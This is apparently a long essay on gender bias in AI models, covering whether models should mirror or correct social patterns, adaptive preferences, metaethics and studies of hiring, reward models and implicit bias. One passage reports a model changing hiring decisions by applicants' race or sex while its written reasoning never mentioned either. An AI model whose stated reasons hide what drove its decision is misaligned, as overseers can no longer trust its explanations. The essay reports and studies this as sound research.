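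The last two columns come from a smaller test, with about 20 scenarios in each domain. Bhargava and colleagues deleted the word "likely" from the descriptive prompt, leaving only "in the real world" to signal a prediction. GPT-OSS 120B's separation almost disappeared, and Opus 4.6 fell from first place to third. Deleting "should" from the other prompt had little effect, because the prompt still called the model the sole decision-maker. Some models therefore need an explicit cue to describe the world as it is, and people asking ordinary questions won't always include one.

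Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that their separation score doesn't measure whether a model's descriptions are accurate. In one scenario, a white man and a Black man have both pleaded guilty to loitering. They have equally clean records, and the probation department recommends the same $250 fine and 20 hours of community service for each. If asked for the most likely sentences, a well-informed lawyer would probably predict the same one for both. Black defendants can receive harsher sentences on average even if a harsher sentence isn't the most likely result in this case. Yet the score rewards a model for predicting a difference, which Opus 4.6 did in 95% of the criminal justice scenarios and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5's answers may leave out a real disparity, but Opus 4.6 may be exaggerating one by turning a gap in averages into a prediction about nearly every pair. A better answer would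 give the odds of different outcomes for each person.

The two tests also differ on guesses about individuals. Bhargava and colleagues count it as good description when a model predicts that a landlord will prefer the white applicant. Huang and colleagues count it as bias when a model uses group crime rates to guess who shoplifted. Both questions are about what is likely, but a security guard may search someone because of the guess about shoplifting, whereas the prediction about the landlord can warn the applicant. Whether a question is descriptive therefore depends on what someone will do with the answer, which may not be clear from the question's wording.

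### When a pattern is a good reason

The rule that patterns are not reasons is too simple for some decisions. Wang and colleagues ask whether more effort should go into recruiting Black management analysts, white ones, or neither. They count the underrepresented group as the correct answer, so the existing pattern is a reason for the effort. Bhargava and colleagues aim for equal treatment, but note that some theories of justice support choosing the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal.

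Supporters of separation can refine the rule to say that a pattern may be evidence of an injustice that needs a remedy, but not of what a particular person deserves. A shortage of Black analysts could justify a recruitment campaign without counting against any applicant. This principle is better, though someone who believes that fairness always means identical treatment will still reject the campaign. Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may want different answers, and advise against averaging their question sets into one score.

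Models have trouble judging when to treat groups differently, even when researchers break the judgement into steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, 2026) first asked ten models whether a situation justified treating groups differently, then asked for a decision. This beat the other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But the models' first answers were often lopsided. Half the questions in each set justify a distinction, yet GPT-5.6 Luna found one justified in 97% of the questions on affirmative action and 11% of those on cultural appropriation. In two of the four sets, giving the models the correct answer to the first step made little difference to their decisions.

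The wording of the questions can matter more than the choice of model. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tried 22 prompt combinations and found that Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness on the affirmative action questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. A single score on such a test is therefore weak evidence about how a model will answer real users.

Developers can also train models to make the distinction, but they must first decide which prompts fall on each side. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled a pair "invariant" if both versions should get the same response, "dependent" if the response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either approach is acceptable. For invariant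 pairs, their best method swaps the gendered words, compares the answers written for a woman with those written for a man, and trains the model to make them score equally well.

Demir and colleagues found that ordinary training for helpfulness widened unwarranted differences between groups in the small model they used. The new method slowed this widening but did not prevent it. When they trained on all three kinds of pair and applied the method only to the invariant ones, the model still answered well where race or gender mattered. They describe their labels as "contestable normative claims" and chose not to release the scoring rules, to avoid presenting them as the truth.

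### Requests that are neither

Users often want neither a fact nor a judgement about how to treat someone, and don't specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Wang and colleagues call these requests correlation tasks. More than half of the benchmarks they reviewed use them, but they wrote none of their own because they considered the prompts too underspecified to have a correct answer.

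The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" means that someone is a doctor, without indicating the person's sex. Google Translate used to translate it as "he is a doctor", but used "she" in the equivalent sentence about a nurse (Johnson, 2020, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*). Since December 2018 it has given both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". Google explained that a single translation had "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". The original method detected that the Turkish was gender-neutral, generated a feminine and a masculine version, and checked them before showing both (Google Research, *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*).

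Separation handles this case well. The original sentence doesn't specify the doctor's sex, so a translation that supplies one adds a claim, and offering both options shows the user what is missing. Employment figures aren't relevant. But the design has practical limits. Google warns on its help page that the feature doesn't work with every option in the service. A novel with ten characters of unstated sex would have 1,024 combinations of "he" and "she". A translator could ask the author, or write "they" throughout, which keeps the ambiguity but may read oddly over 300 pages.

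Context makes clear whom an image model should show in some pictures, such as the German soldier, but not in others. Suppose a hospital with a surgical team of five men and one woman asks for a picture of the team. In an annual report, the picture describes the staff, so showing six women would mislead readers. On a recruitment poster, it invites people to apply, and the hospital may reasonably want to show the people it hopes to attract. The prompt could be identical in both cases. The model can usually find out which kind of picture is wanted by asking what it is for, but a picture for a birthday card serves neither purpose.

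A medical student asks which of two surgical specialties she should enter. In one of them, women are promoted less often than men with the same record. That statistic is relevant to her choice, as pay and hours are, but a promotion committee must not treat it as a reason to pass her over. The rule against using patterns as reasons therefore has to depend on who is asking, because it should restrain people who treat others unfairly without keeping information from those they treat unfairly.

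A model can tell her the figure, explain what researchers know about its causes and compare particular employers, so that she can decide how much it matters. A single recommendation is harder. If the model sends every such woman to the other specialty, it helps keep the first one male, but if it ignores the gap, it leaves her unprepared for it. Her own interests should probably come before the specialty's gender balance, since she asked for advice about her career.

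The right response is less clear if she never mentions promotion and the model knows her sex only from an earlier conversation. Demir and colleagues mark a response down for unsolicited comments on demographic details that are irrelevant to the request. Her sex is arguably relevant here, but a woman who has heard the warning many times may find it tiresome. The developer has to set a default for when the model should give the warning.

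The distinction between description and recommendation doesn't settle how to classify a story. Someone who sees fiction as a picture of society will class it with descriptions, while someone who worries about its effect on children will treat it more like a recommendation. Offering two versions, as Google Translate does, works for a sentence but is clumsy when someone wants a bedtime story about a nurse. Wang and colleagues recommend interventions designed around people's needs for creative writing, but they don't choose a particular distribution of characters.

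Separating description from recommendation reduces the number of disputed requests, because in many cases a realistic setting, a stated purpose or a quick question to the user will show which one the user wants. For the rest, the developer must choose a default or let users set one, and the arguments for mirroring and for correcting social patterns still apply to that choice.

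## Do observed preferences deserve deference?

Supporters of mirroring give weight to what people choose, say and rate highly, partly out of respect for users and partly because they doubt that developers know better. Both reasons are somewhat weaker if people have those preferences because they had few other options.

Suppose Marta, a bookkeeper at a furniture company, has a one-year-old son. The only nursery in her town has a two-year waiting list, and the company has moved two other mothers into worse-paid jobs after maternity leave. Marta tells an AI model that she would prefer to give up paid work and asks for its advice.

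### What Marta prefers

A revealed preference is one that economists infer from behaviour. If Marta resigns, she reveals that she preferred being at home to that job on those terms. A stated preference is what she says she wants, which may differ from what she does. She might say for years that she would rather be at home, but keep going to work because of the rent. An informed preference is the one she would have if she knew the relevant facts, such as how resigning would affect her pension or that she had a legal right to ask for shorter hours.

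Better information doesn't change a person's options. Marta may know everything about the nursery's waiting list and still decide to leave, because knowing about the list doesn't shorten it. The dispute about preferences is mostly about what she would want if the town had enough nursery places.

AI researchers usually work from choices or from stated comparisons. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to an exponential:

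P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

U(c) is the option's expected value to the person, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose 80 of every 100 mothers in Marta's town leave work. The odds are 4 to 1, so β times the gap in value between leaving and staying must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, leaving is better by 1.39, and if β is 2, it is better by about 0.69. The figures fit equally well if β is −1, meaning staying is better by 1.39 and most mothers choose what is worse for them. The choices alone don't rule this out, though nobody believes it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such readings either.

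The estimate also reflects both the mothers' preferences and the nursery's waiting list. A developer who concluded from this town that mothers like being at home would make poor predictions about mothers in a town with enough nurseries.

### Sour grapes

In a fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), the philosopher Jon Elster observed that a planner who cares only about satisfying wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. An adaptive preference is shaped by having few or unjust options. Elster used the term more narrowly, for preferences that adjust unconsciously to relieve the frustration of wanting what one can't have.

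Elster distinguished adaptation from other changes that can look similar. Marta may have discovered during her maternity leave that she enjoys being at home, or she may have deliberately decided to care less about promotion. He suggested some ways to tell the difference. Suppose that before the nursery cut its places, Marta would have chosen part-time work with a nursery place over staying at home, but now she says she would rather be at home even if someone offered her both. If only the available options have changed, this reversal suggests that her preference isn't autonomous. If her old ranking returns when the nursery reopens its places, she had probably adapted; otherwise, she had probably learned something about herself. A mother who leaves work despite having a nursery place and a fair employer has not adapted to a lack of choice.

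A chatbot can't observe Marta over several years. It can ask whether she would still want to leave if she had a nursery place, but a woman who had fully adapted to her circumstances would say yes. Elster concluded that ethics has to consider how a preference formed as well as what it is for, though he admitted that he had no general definition of an autonomous want.

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who had long been deprived. Sen and Williams wrote in their introduction that a person living under severe oppression may lack the courage to desire freedom, so freedom can be valuable to someone who never asks for it. Elsewhere Sen cited a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human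 Development* (2000), described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them. Jayamma took this to be how things were, so she did not protest.

The survey is good evidence that people's reports can be misleading about health, which a doctor can check. No comparable examination would show whether Marta is better off at home. Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure certain real opportunities for everyone, including education and control over property, whether or not people ask for them, and should leave each person free not to use them.

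People who stop adapting may also become less content. Elster considered the possibility that industrialisation in Britain raised people's hopes faster than their incomes, leaving them materially better off but more frustrated. Anyone who judged the change only by total satisfaction would have to regret it. Elster did not, because he thought autonomy could sometimes matter more. The frustration still matters, though. If a model describes the career Marta could have had in a town with more nurseries, she may end the conversation unhappier and no closer to a nursery place.

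### Which preferences to leave out

A utilitarian who defines the good as satisfying preferences may still refuse to count some of them. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. But he distinguished manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on mistakes or strong emotion, from true preferences, which the person would have with all the facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. He then excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when they are true preferences, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

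If Marta's manager enjoys humiliating mothers, Harsanyi would give his enjoyment no weight. But most people who think mothers belong at home bear them no malice. Marta's father-in-law may sincerely believe that having the mother at home is best for the child. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a broader category, external preferences, which are preferences about what other people should have or do. It includes the father-in-law's preference and that of a campaigner who wants more mothers in paid work, so a developer who excluded external preferences would ignore views on both sides.

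In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences" and looks for its justification in a person's own preferences. Marta might want to resign and also wish she were less easily discouraged. Someone who puts that wish first is still following Marta's preferences. Goodin also allows for implicit preferences, which follow from a person's other aims even if she doesn't acknowledge them. He borrows the example of a driver who refuses to wear a seat belt. A serious injury would ruin almost any plan the driver has, so an official can disregard the refusal for the sake of the driver's own aims.

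Implicit preferences are much harder to identify in Marta's case. Leaving work would serve some of her aims and set back others, so an adviser could find an implicit preference to support either answer. Goodin was writing mainly about officials who make rules for millions of people and can't question each driver, but a model can ask Marta what she prefers.

Goodin would rather discard a degrading preference at the start than block the results it would produce, because he thinks counting it is disrespectful even if it never prevails. For a developer, this would mean removing ratings from people who marked an answer down because it took a working mother seriously. But a rating often comes without the rater's reasons, so the developer may only be able to block the results.

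### Bargaining with unjust norms

Marta has no nursery place and faces a likely demotion, so leaving may be the best choice open to her. Critics of adaptive preferences can make women like her sound confused. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who veil and live in seclusion. They dislike parts of the practice and value others, including their standing in the community. On Narayan's account, they choose the practice as a whole because they lack the power to keep only the parts they value.

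In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader considers a girl who leaves school to marry because there are no decent jobs for girls who finish, while marriage offers some security. She may dream of a career and still judge, correctly, that taking a stand would require too great a sacrifice. An official who assumes that she has learned to think little of herself has little reason to ask why she left. If girls are leaving because the school is violent, he may miss this and harm her by forcing her to go back.

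Khader also objects to theories in which living under oppression deprives a person of autonomy. We usually defer to people's decisions about their own lives because we regard them as autonomous, so under these theories the people with the worst options have the weakest claim to deference. Khader offers little evidence in the essay on how often well-meant programmes do harm, but this objection doesn't depend on such evidence.

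Khader's position doesn't require her to approve of the girl's circumstances. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her earlier book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks adaptive preferences are a problem because they don't lead to a flourishing life. So she too needs an account of what a good life includes, although she doesn't use it to deny that women are reasonable agents.

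A defender of preferences can explain what is wrong with Marta's situation without calling her preference defective. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, defends preference satisfaction as a measure of wellbeing against the argument from adaptation. Marta may prefer staying home to her present job, but prefer a job with a nursery place to either. If so, she is choosing the best of a bad set of options and missing what she wants most. This explanation no longer works if she has stopped wanting such a job, and then only the argument from adaptation explains what she may have lost. She might send the model the same message whether or not she still wants the job.

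### A better-informed self

Some philosophers, including Peter Railton, define a person's good as what a fully informed version of herself would want for her as she actually is. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubt that this idealized self could determine what is good for her.

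To compare ten years at home with ten years at work, the adviser would have to know what living each is like. Sobel argues that the order of the experiences would affect the comparison. Someone who has run an accounts department will experience days with a toddler differently from someone who has never had a job. To avoid this, the adviser might forget each life before starting the next and then recover all the memories at once, but a person in that strange condition might not judge either life well. Rosati adds that someone able to absorb so much would have a different personality and different concerns from Marta's, so it is unclear why Marta should accept that person's verdict.

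These objections are serious when the standard is full information, but they hardly affect modest corrections. Marta would still be the same person after learning that she can ask for shorter hours.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI take people's extrapolated wishes as its goal. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky applies the idea to all of humanity. The AI would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together, wherever people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a muddled preference held by 60%, so agreement isn't a simple majority vote. The AI would need more agreement to steer people into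 a particular future than to prevent one, and if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would stop rather than guess.

Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and her extrapolated wishes "distance". The distance is short if she would readily agree with those wishes once someone explained them, and long if she would find them incomprehensible. He advises people who want to help a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. He wrote this rule for people and suggested different precautions for a superintelligence, but it suits today's chatbots because they can easily misjudge a stranger from a few messages. Under this rule, a model may tell Marta about shorter hours, but once she has heard the case for staying and rejected it, the model should not treat her as someone who secretly wants a career.

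Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the proposal to an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it. No developer can carry out the procedure now, so anyone who claims that humanity, on reflection, would want 50% of fictional nurses to be men, or 13%, is guessing.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that appealing to informed preferences doesn't settle how to treat preferences that have adapted to oppressive conditions, because an adapted preference is no better informed than the one it replaced. They suggest that developers align each AI system with norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences.

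They argue that developers already do this to some extent. A rater who compares two answers usually judges how helpful, truthful or harmless each one is, not which she would enjoy more, so her ratings are evidence of how well the answers meet a standard. If this is right, a developer who finds that raters mildly favour stories with female nurses hasn't necessarily discovered a preference that a model should reproduce. The raters may have misjudged the quality of the stories.

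According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant helps someone make an informed choice and attends to the values behind her request, without claiming to be certain what she wants or which of two difficult options is better. It lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it respects other people's interests. A model following these norms might ask Marta what she hopes to gain by leaving, explain how resigning would affect her pension and her chances of returning to work, and mention that demoting her after maternity leave may be illegal. If she still wanted to resign, it would help her write the letter. It would not praise full-time motherhood or urge her to stay for the sake of equality.

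This is sound advice for Marta's conversation, but it leaves much open. Two people may agree that an assistant should respect Marta's values but disagree about whether it should raise her employer's treatment of mothers if she hasn't. Ideals of assistance can also contain stereotypes. For much of the twentieth century, many employers pictured a good secretary as a deferential woman. And a storyteller's role is less definite than an adviser's, since a novelist, a children's publisher and a careers office might each portray a nurse differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the norms, so the result would depend partly on who took part.

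### What adaptation doesn't prove

Showing that a preference is adaptive weakens the case for deferring to it, but doesn't by itself justify replacing it with one the developer considers better. Similarly, if a lawyer shows that a witness was drunk, the jury has less reason to believe the witness but no new reason to believe the lawyer's version of events.

Suppose that, before considering Marta's statement that she wants to leave work, we think the odds are even that leaving would be good for her. If women in her position are four times as likely to say this when leaving would be good for them as when it wouldn't, her statement raises the probability to 80%. If scarce childcare leads nearly all of them to say it, the ratio might be only 1.2, and the probability about 55%. The more her preference reflects scarcity, the closer the probability is to 50%. Lowering it below 50% would require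 separate evidence that leaving would be bad for her, such as a high risk of poverty if her marriage ended.

The developer's ideal may be adaptive too. Many AI developers live in places where income and status depend on a career, which gives people good reason to persuade themselves that they want one. Elster favoured basing social choices on informed preferences, but he meant the preferences of the individuals concerned and "not of some superior body".

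Marta's right to decide doesn't depend on how good her preference is as evidence. If a patient refuses an operation for poor reasons, the surgeon still must not operate. For the same reason, a model should help Marta with her resignation letter even if she will probably regret sending it.

That right covers her own life, not how a model portrays mothers to other people. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of mothers in her town say they prefer to be at home. A model should report the figure accurately if asked. But the figure is weak evidence of what the mothers would want if there were enough nurseries, so it gives a developer little reason to have fictional mothers give up work. It also gives the developer no reason to have them all keep their jobs.

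The argument from adaptation does support giving people more options. Opening a nursery overrides nobody's wishes, and what mothers do once it opens is better evidence of their preferences than what they said before. Khader suggests that removing early marriage as an option may make sense only if the girl gets a realistic alternative that she recognises as realistic. A chatbot can mention existing options that Marta doesn't know about, though it can't create new ones.

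### What "correct" could mean

Supporters of correction still have to say what makes their ideal the right one. Their answer depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If it is wrong to push mothers out of their jobs, it was equally wrong in 1900, when many people accepted it. For a realist, a popular pattern can be mistaken, and correcting a model means bringing it closer to the moral truth. But a developer can also be mistaken, and realism doesn't provide a way to find out whether the pattern or the developer is wrong.

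A constructivist holds that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure or standpoint would produce. In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Mothers could reasonably reject a rule that lets employers demote them for having children. A constructivist can call the practice wrong even in a town where mothers put up with it, because people with no alternative haven't freely agreed. Correcting a model means bringing it into line with such rules, and the objections of women like Marta help show what those rules are.

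Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or some other group. They can still speak of correcting a model, for example when a country's constitution proclaims equality but its employers demote mothers. They have more difficulty saying what counts as correct when a model has users in many countries, or when members of one society disagree. Relativism also doesn't imply that developers everywhere should mirror local norms. As Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972), a rule that everyone must respect other societies' values is itself a universal moral claim.

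Harsanyi thought that rational argument could prove only conditional commands, such as what to do *if* you want to act in a way that an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve of. The duty in CEDAW can be read similarly. If a state has joined the treaty, it must try to change stereotyped roles, because international law requires states to carry out their agreements in good faith. Realists, constructivists and relativists can all accept this, as can people who think that no moral claim is true. In his introduction to a 1949 UNESCO collection on human rights, the philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

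The treaty therefore gives a government a legal reason to act, but it doesn't prove to a sceptic that equality is the right ideal. Officials applying Article 5(a) also can't avoid moral judgement altogether, since they may have to decide whether a pattern such as mothers leaving work comes from a stereotype or from what the mothers want.

Article 11(2) is more useful for Marta. It requires states to ban dismissal for pregnancy or maternity leave, introduce paid leave or comparable benefits without loss of the mother's former job or seniority, and encourage a network of childcare facilities. A government that did all this would improve Marta's options without having to decide whether her preference was adaptive.

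## Do models mirror society now?

Deferring to what people choose and say would require a model that reflects their choices and statements accurately. Supporters and critics of mirroring often assume that today's models already do this. For example, UN Women's *Artificial intelligence and gender equality* (2024) states that AI "mirrors the gender bias in our society". If this assumption is wrong, leaving a model alone doesn't preserve existing patterns, and people who want to preserve them have as much work to do as people who want to change them.

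### An age gap the census doesn't show

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues showed in 2017 that a model can amplify a pattern in its training data. The cook was a woman in about 67% of the training photographs of people cooking, but in 84% of the model's predictions.

Measuring whether a model amplifies a stereotype requires a true figure for comparison. Employment statistics give the share of nurses who are women, and the four models that wrote "she" in at least 98% of their nurse stories clearly exceeded it. Most stereotypes have no such figure. No statistics record how ambitious men are, for example. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) chose to study age in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* because official records cover it.

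The US census shows no clear age difference between working women and men since 2009, but pictures on the internet do. Guilbeault and colleagues analysed 657,035 Google images for categories such as "doctor", using human coders' judgements of each face's sex and age group, and found that the women looked younger on average. Among celebrities whose true ages the researchers knew, women were 3.3 years younger than men in Wikipedia's pictures and 6.5 years younger in those on the film database IMDb. In the sales industry, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but the men looked older in Google's images.

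Language models pick up the association between women and youth from text. The researchers placed 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", on a scale from female to male and another from young to old, based on how GPT-2 Large represents the words. Positions on the two scales had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-2 Large dates from 2019, but eight other models showed similar patterns.

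In the most direct test, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024, half under female names and half under male names. It made the women on average 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation, with 0.9 years less experience. The model then scored résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 30 years the difference is 1.2 points, which could matter if a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list. Older men received the highest scores, but among young applicants women scored higher than men.

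The model exaggerated the gap in the workforce, because its résumés show a gap of 1.6 years where the census shows none. It may still have weakened the pattern in its training data, since the gap among celebrities online is larger than 1.6 years, although celebrities are a poor sample of what the model learned from.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Post-training may make models mirror society less faithfully, because it rewards answers that people approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 open base models with their post-trained versions on how well each predicted 10,050 decisions that real people made in multi-round games.

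In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. The researchers gave a model the record of a game up to the point where a person had to accept or reject an offer, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They then measured how closely these probabilities matched people's choices. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to play a selfish character, barely changed the result.

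The result reversed in simpler situations. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, but not in later rounds. Shapira and colleagues argue that people facing a new, simple choice tend to behave roughly as theory recommends, but once they have a history with an opponent, they also bluff and retaliate. Raters seldom reward this behavior, so post-trained models underestimate how common it is.

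This pattern is hard to explain as general damage from post-training, because a damaged model would have done worse everywhere. But the study covered games, not stereotypes, and the people in it played against AI opponents, usually without knowing it. A base model that wins a comparison is also only more accurate than its partner, and may still be inaccurate.

For gender, the direction of the change is less predictable. When Gadhia and colleagues followed OLMo 3 through training, the odds that a character was female rose after each stage. An even shift across occupations would make fictional nurses more stereotyped and fictional engineers less so.

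### The opinions that reward models favour

Much of post-training's influence passes through the reward models that developers train on raters' choices. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put 493 questions from Pew surveys to seven open reward models and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A reward model doesn't answer questions, but it scores any answer it receives, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities:

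P(answer) = exp(score of that answer) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers

The reward models were fairly consistent in which groups they resembled most, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely resembled people from the American South who had less formal education. This doesn't fit the assumption that models simply absorb the outlook of Californian engineers.

However, the method's results depend partly on the scale of a reward model's scores, which can be mistaken for opinion. If a reward model scores two answers 1 and 2, the formula gives them probabilities of 27% and 73%. Another model might rank the answers the same way but score them 10 and 20, and the formula would then give the second answer nearly 100%. A reward model that gives every answer a similar score will look evenly split, and will therefore resemble whichever groups are divided. Another weakness is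 that the seven models date from around 2023.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models pairs of sentences, one that followed a stereotype and one that contradicted it. They avoided the problem of scale by recording only which sentence scored higher. They ran 27 models and examined five leading ones in depth. The five scored the sentence that contradicted the stereotype higher when the subject was race or religion, but the stereotypical one higher when it was gender or profession.

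Averaging across traits can hide bias. A model that avoids the stereotype in 60% of 1,000 pairs about race and follows it in 60% of 1,000 pairs about gender has an overall bias of zero. Results also varied between tests of the same trait. The model that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

A developer can't solve this by picking the reward model that ranks highest on general quality. Across 24 reward models, those that scored higher on a standard benchmark tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56). For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which could be chance with so few models, but it gives no sign that higher-scoring models avoid gender stereotypes more. Perhaps raters and developers have paid more attention to racial stereotypes because they find those more offensive, though nobody has shown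 this.

### Hiring experiments

If models simply reproduced old prejudices, they would prefer male applicants for most well-paid jobs. In most recent experiments they prefer women.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, tested how 20 models chose between a man and a woman. In 12 scenarios the person chosen gained something, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in 12 others they lost something, such as a job or a home. Each pair of documents appeared twice, the second time with the names and sexes swapped, so a model that ignored sex would choose women half the time.

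In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions, so in at least 13% of the pairs she won whichever document had her name on it. Removing the line that stated each person's sex, but keeping the names, lowered the figure to 54.1%. In the unfavourable scenarios, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time. The order of the candidates mattered slightly more than their sex, since the models picked the first one listed in 57.2% of the favourable decisions. Ten of the 20 models had written all the documents, which may be more uniform than real applications.

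Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used real IT résumés and changed only the names. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With little other context, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. But when they added a description from the employer's careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. Every gap that emerged favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men, and the gaps by sex were generally smaller. The employer's language about diversity didn't explain the effect, because removing it from Meta's description made little difference.

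The models' explanations did not help detect this. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal processing. They found the direction, u, along which a model's internal state differs between, say, male and female applicants, and the midpoint, b, between the two groups. They then moved each internal state, v, to the midpoint along that direction and left the rest alone:

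v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

This method kept the gaps below 2.5 points in the editable open models but slightly reduced their general ability. It pushes the model towards neither group, so a developer could use it to remove a preference for women as readily as a preference for men.

Models can favor women in hiring and still repeat an older bias by offering them lower pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models on 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated her as more qualified. But most of them suggested a lower salary for her. Averaged across industries, the difference was under three cents in the dollar. The researchers point out that American women working full time earn 16 cents less for every dollar men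 earn, but that figure compares people in different jobs, so it doesn't show that the models are fairer than employers. The models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old.

The effects also depend on race. In the résumé-scoring study described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, being a Black woman raised an applicant's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and being a white woman raised it by 1.4 points, while being a Black man lowered it by 1.4 points. The result for Black men conflicts with Karvonen and Marks's finding that models consistently favored Black applicants. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which studies hiring in Japan, reviews earlier work in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. It also notes a contrary result and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered wording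 in the job description.

There is less evidence about models released in 2026. Bhargava and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in their paired scenarios, but their separation score doesn't show which sex a model favours when it treats two candidates differently.

All these experiments compare models with equal treatment, but human recruiters don't necessarily treat people equally. Science faculty favoured men in the experiment that Wachter and colleagues cite, but Guilbeault and colleagues cite research in which hiring across industries increasingly favours women. The experiments on models are good evidence that many of them discriminate, mostly in favour of women, but they can't show whether the models are copying employers or departing from what employers do.

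### Associations that direct questions miss

Asking a model about stereotypes is a poor way to find out whether it uses them. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases* (Liu and Chu, 2025) tested 12 models by showing them scenarios that contained a social bias and asking whether the scenarios were biased. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly called them unbiased only 3% of the time, GPT-4o 12% and the small Llama 3.1 8B 33%. This test favors models that tend to call things biased, since a model that called every scenario biased would have scored perfectly. The models also missed more biases against historically advantaged groups, such as men, than against disadvantaged ones.

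Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people, who may sincerely reject a stereotype and still link the ideas behind it. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024; a version appeared in PNAS in 2025) adapted a psychological test to models. The model must match each word in a list, which might include "wedding" and "office", with one of two words representing different groups, such as the names Julia and Ben. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that most current models that passed direct tests of bias still produced stereotyped pairings on this test, including racist and sexist ones. When prompted to reconsider, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its answer.

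The test makes a model assign a word such as "wedding" to either Julia or Ben, with no option to choose both, so the pairings may exaggerate how much the association matters in ordinary use. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such bias falls in some cases when models reason before answering. It also presents the view that implicit bias need not come from prejudice, because any system that learns which words occur together will pick up the regularities of its surroundings. On that view, the pairings are the closest thing to a mirror in current models, though they reflect written language rather than the population.

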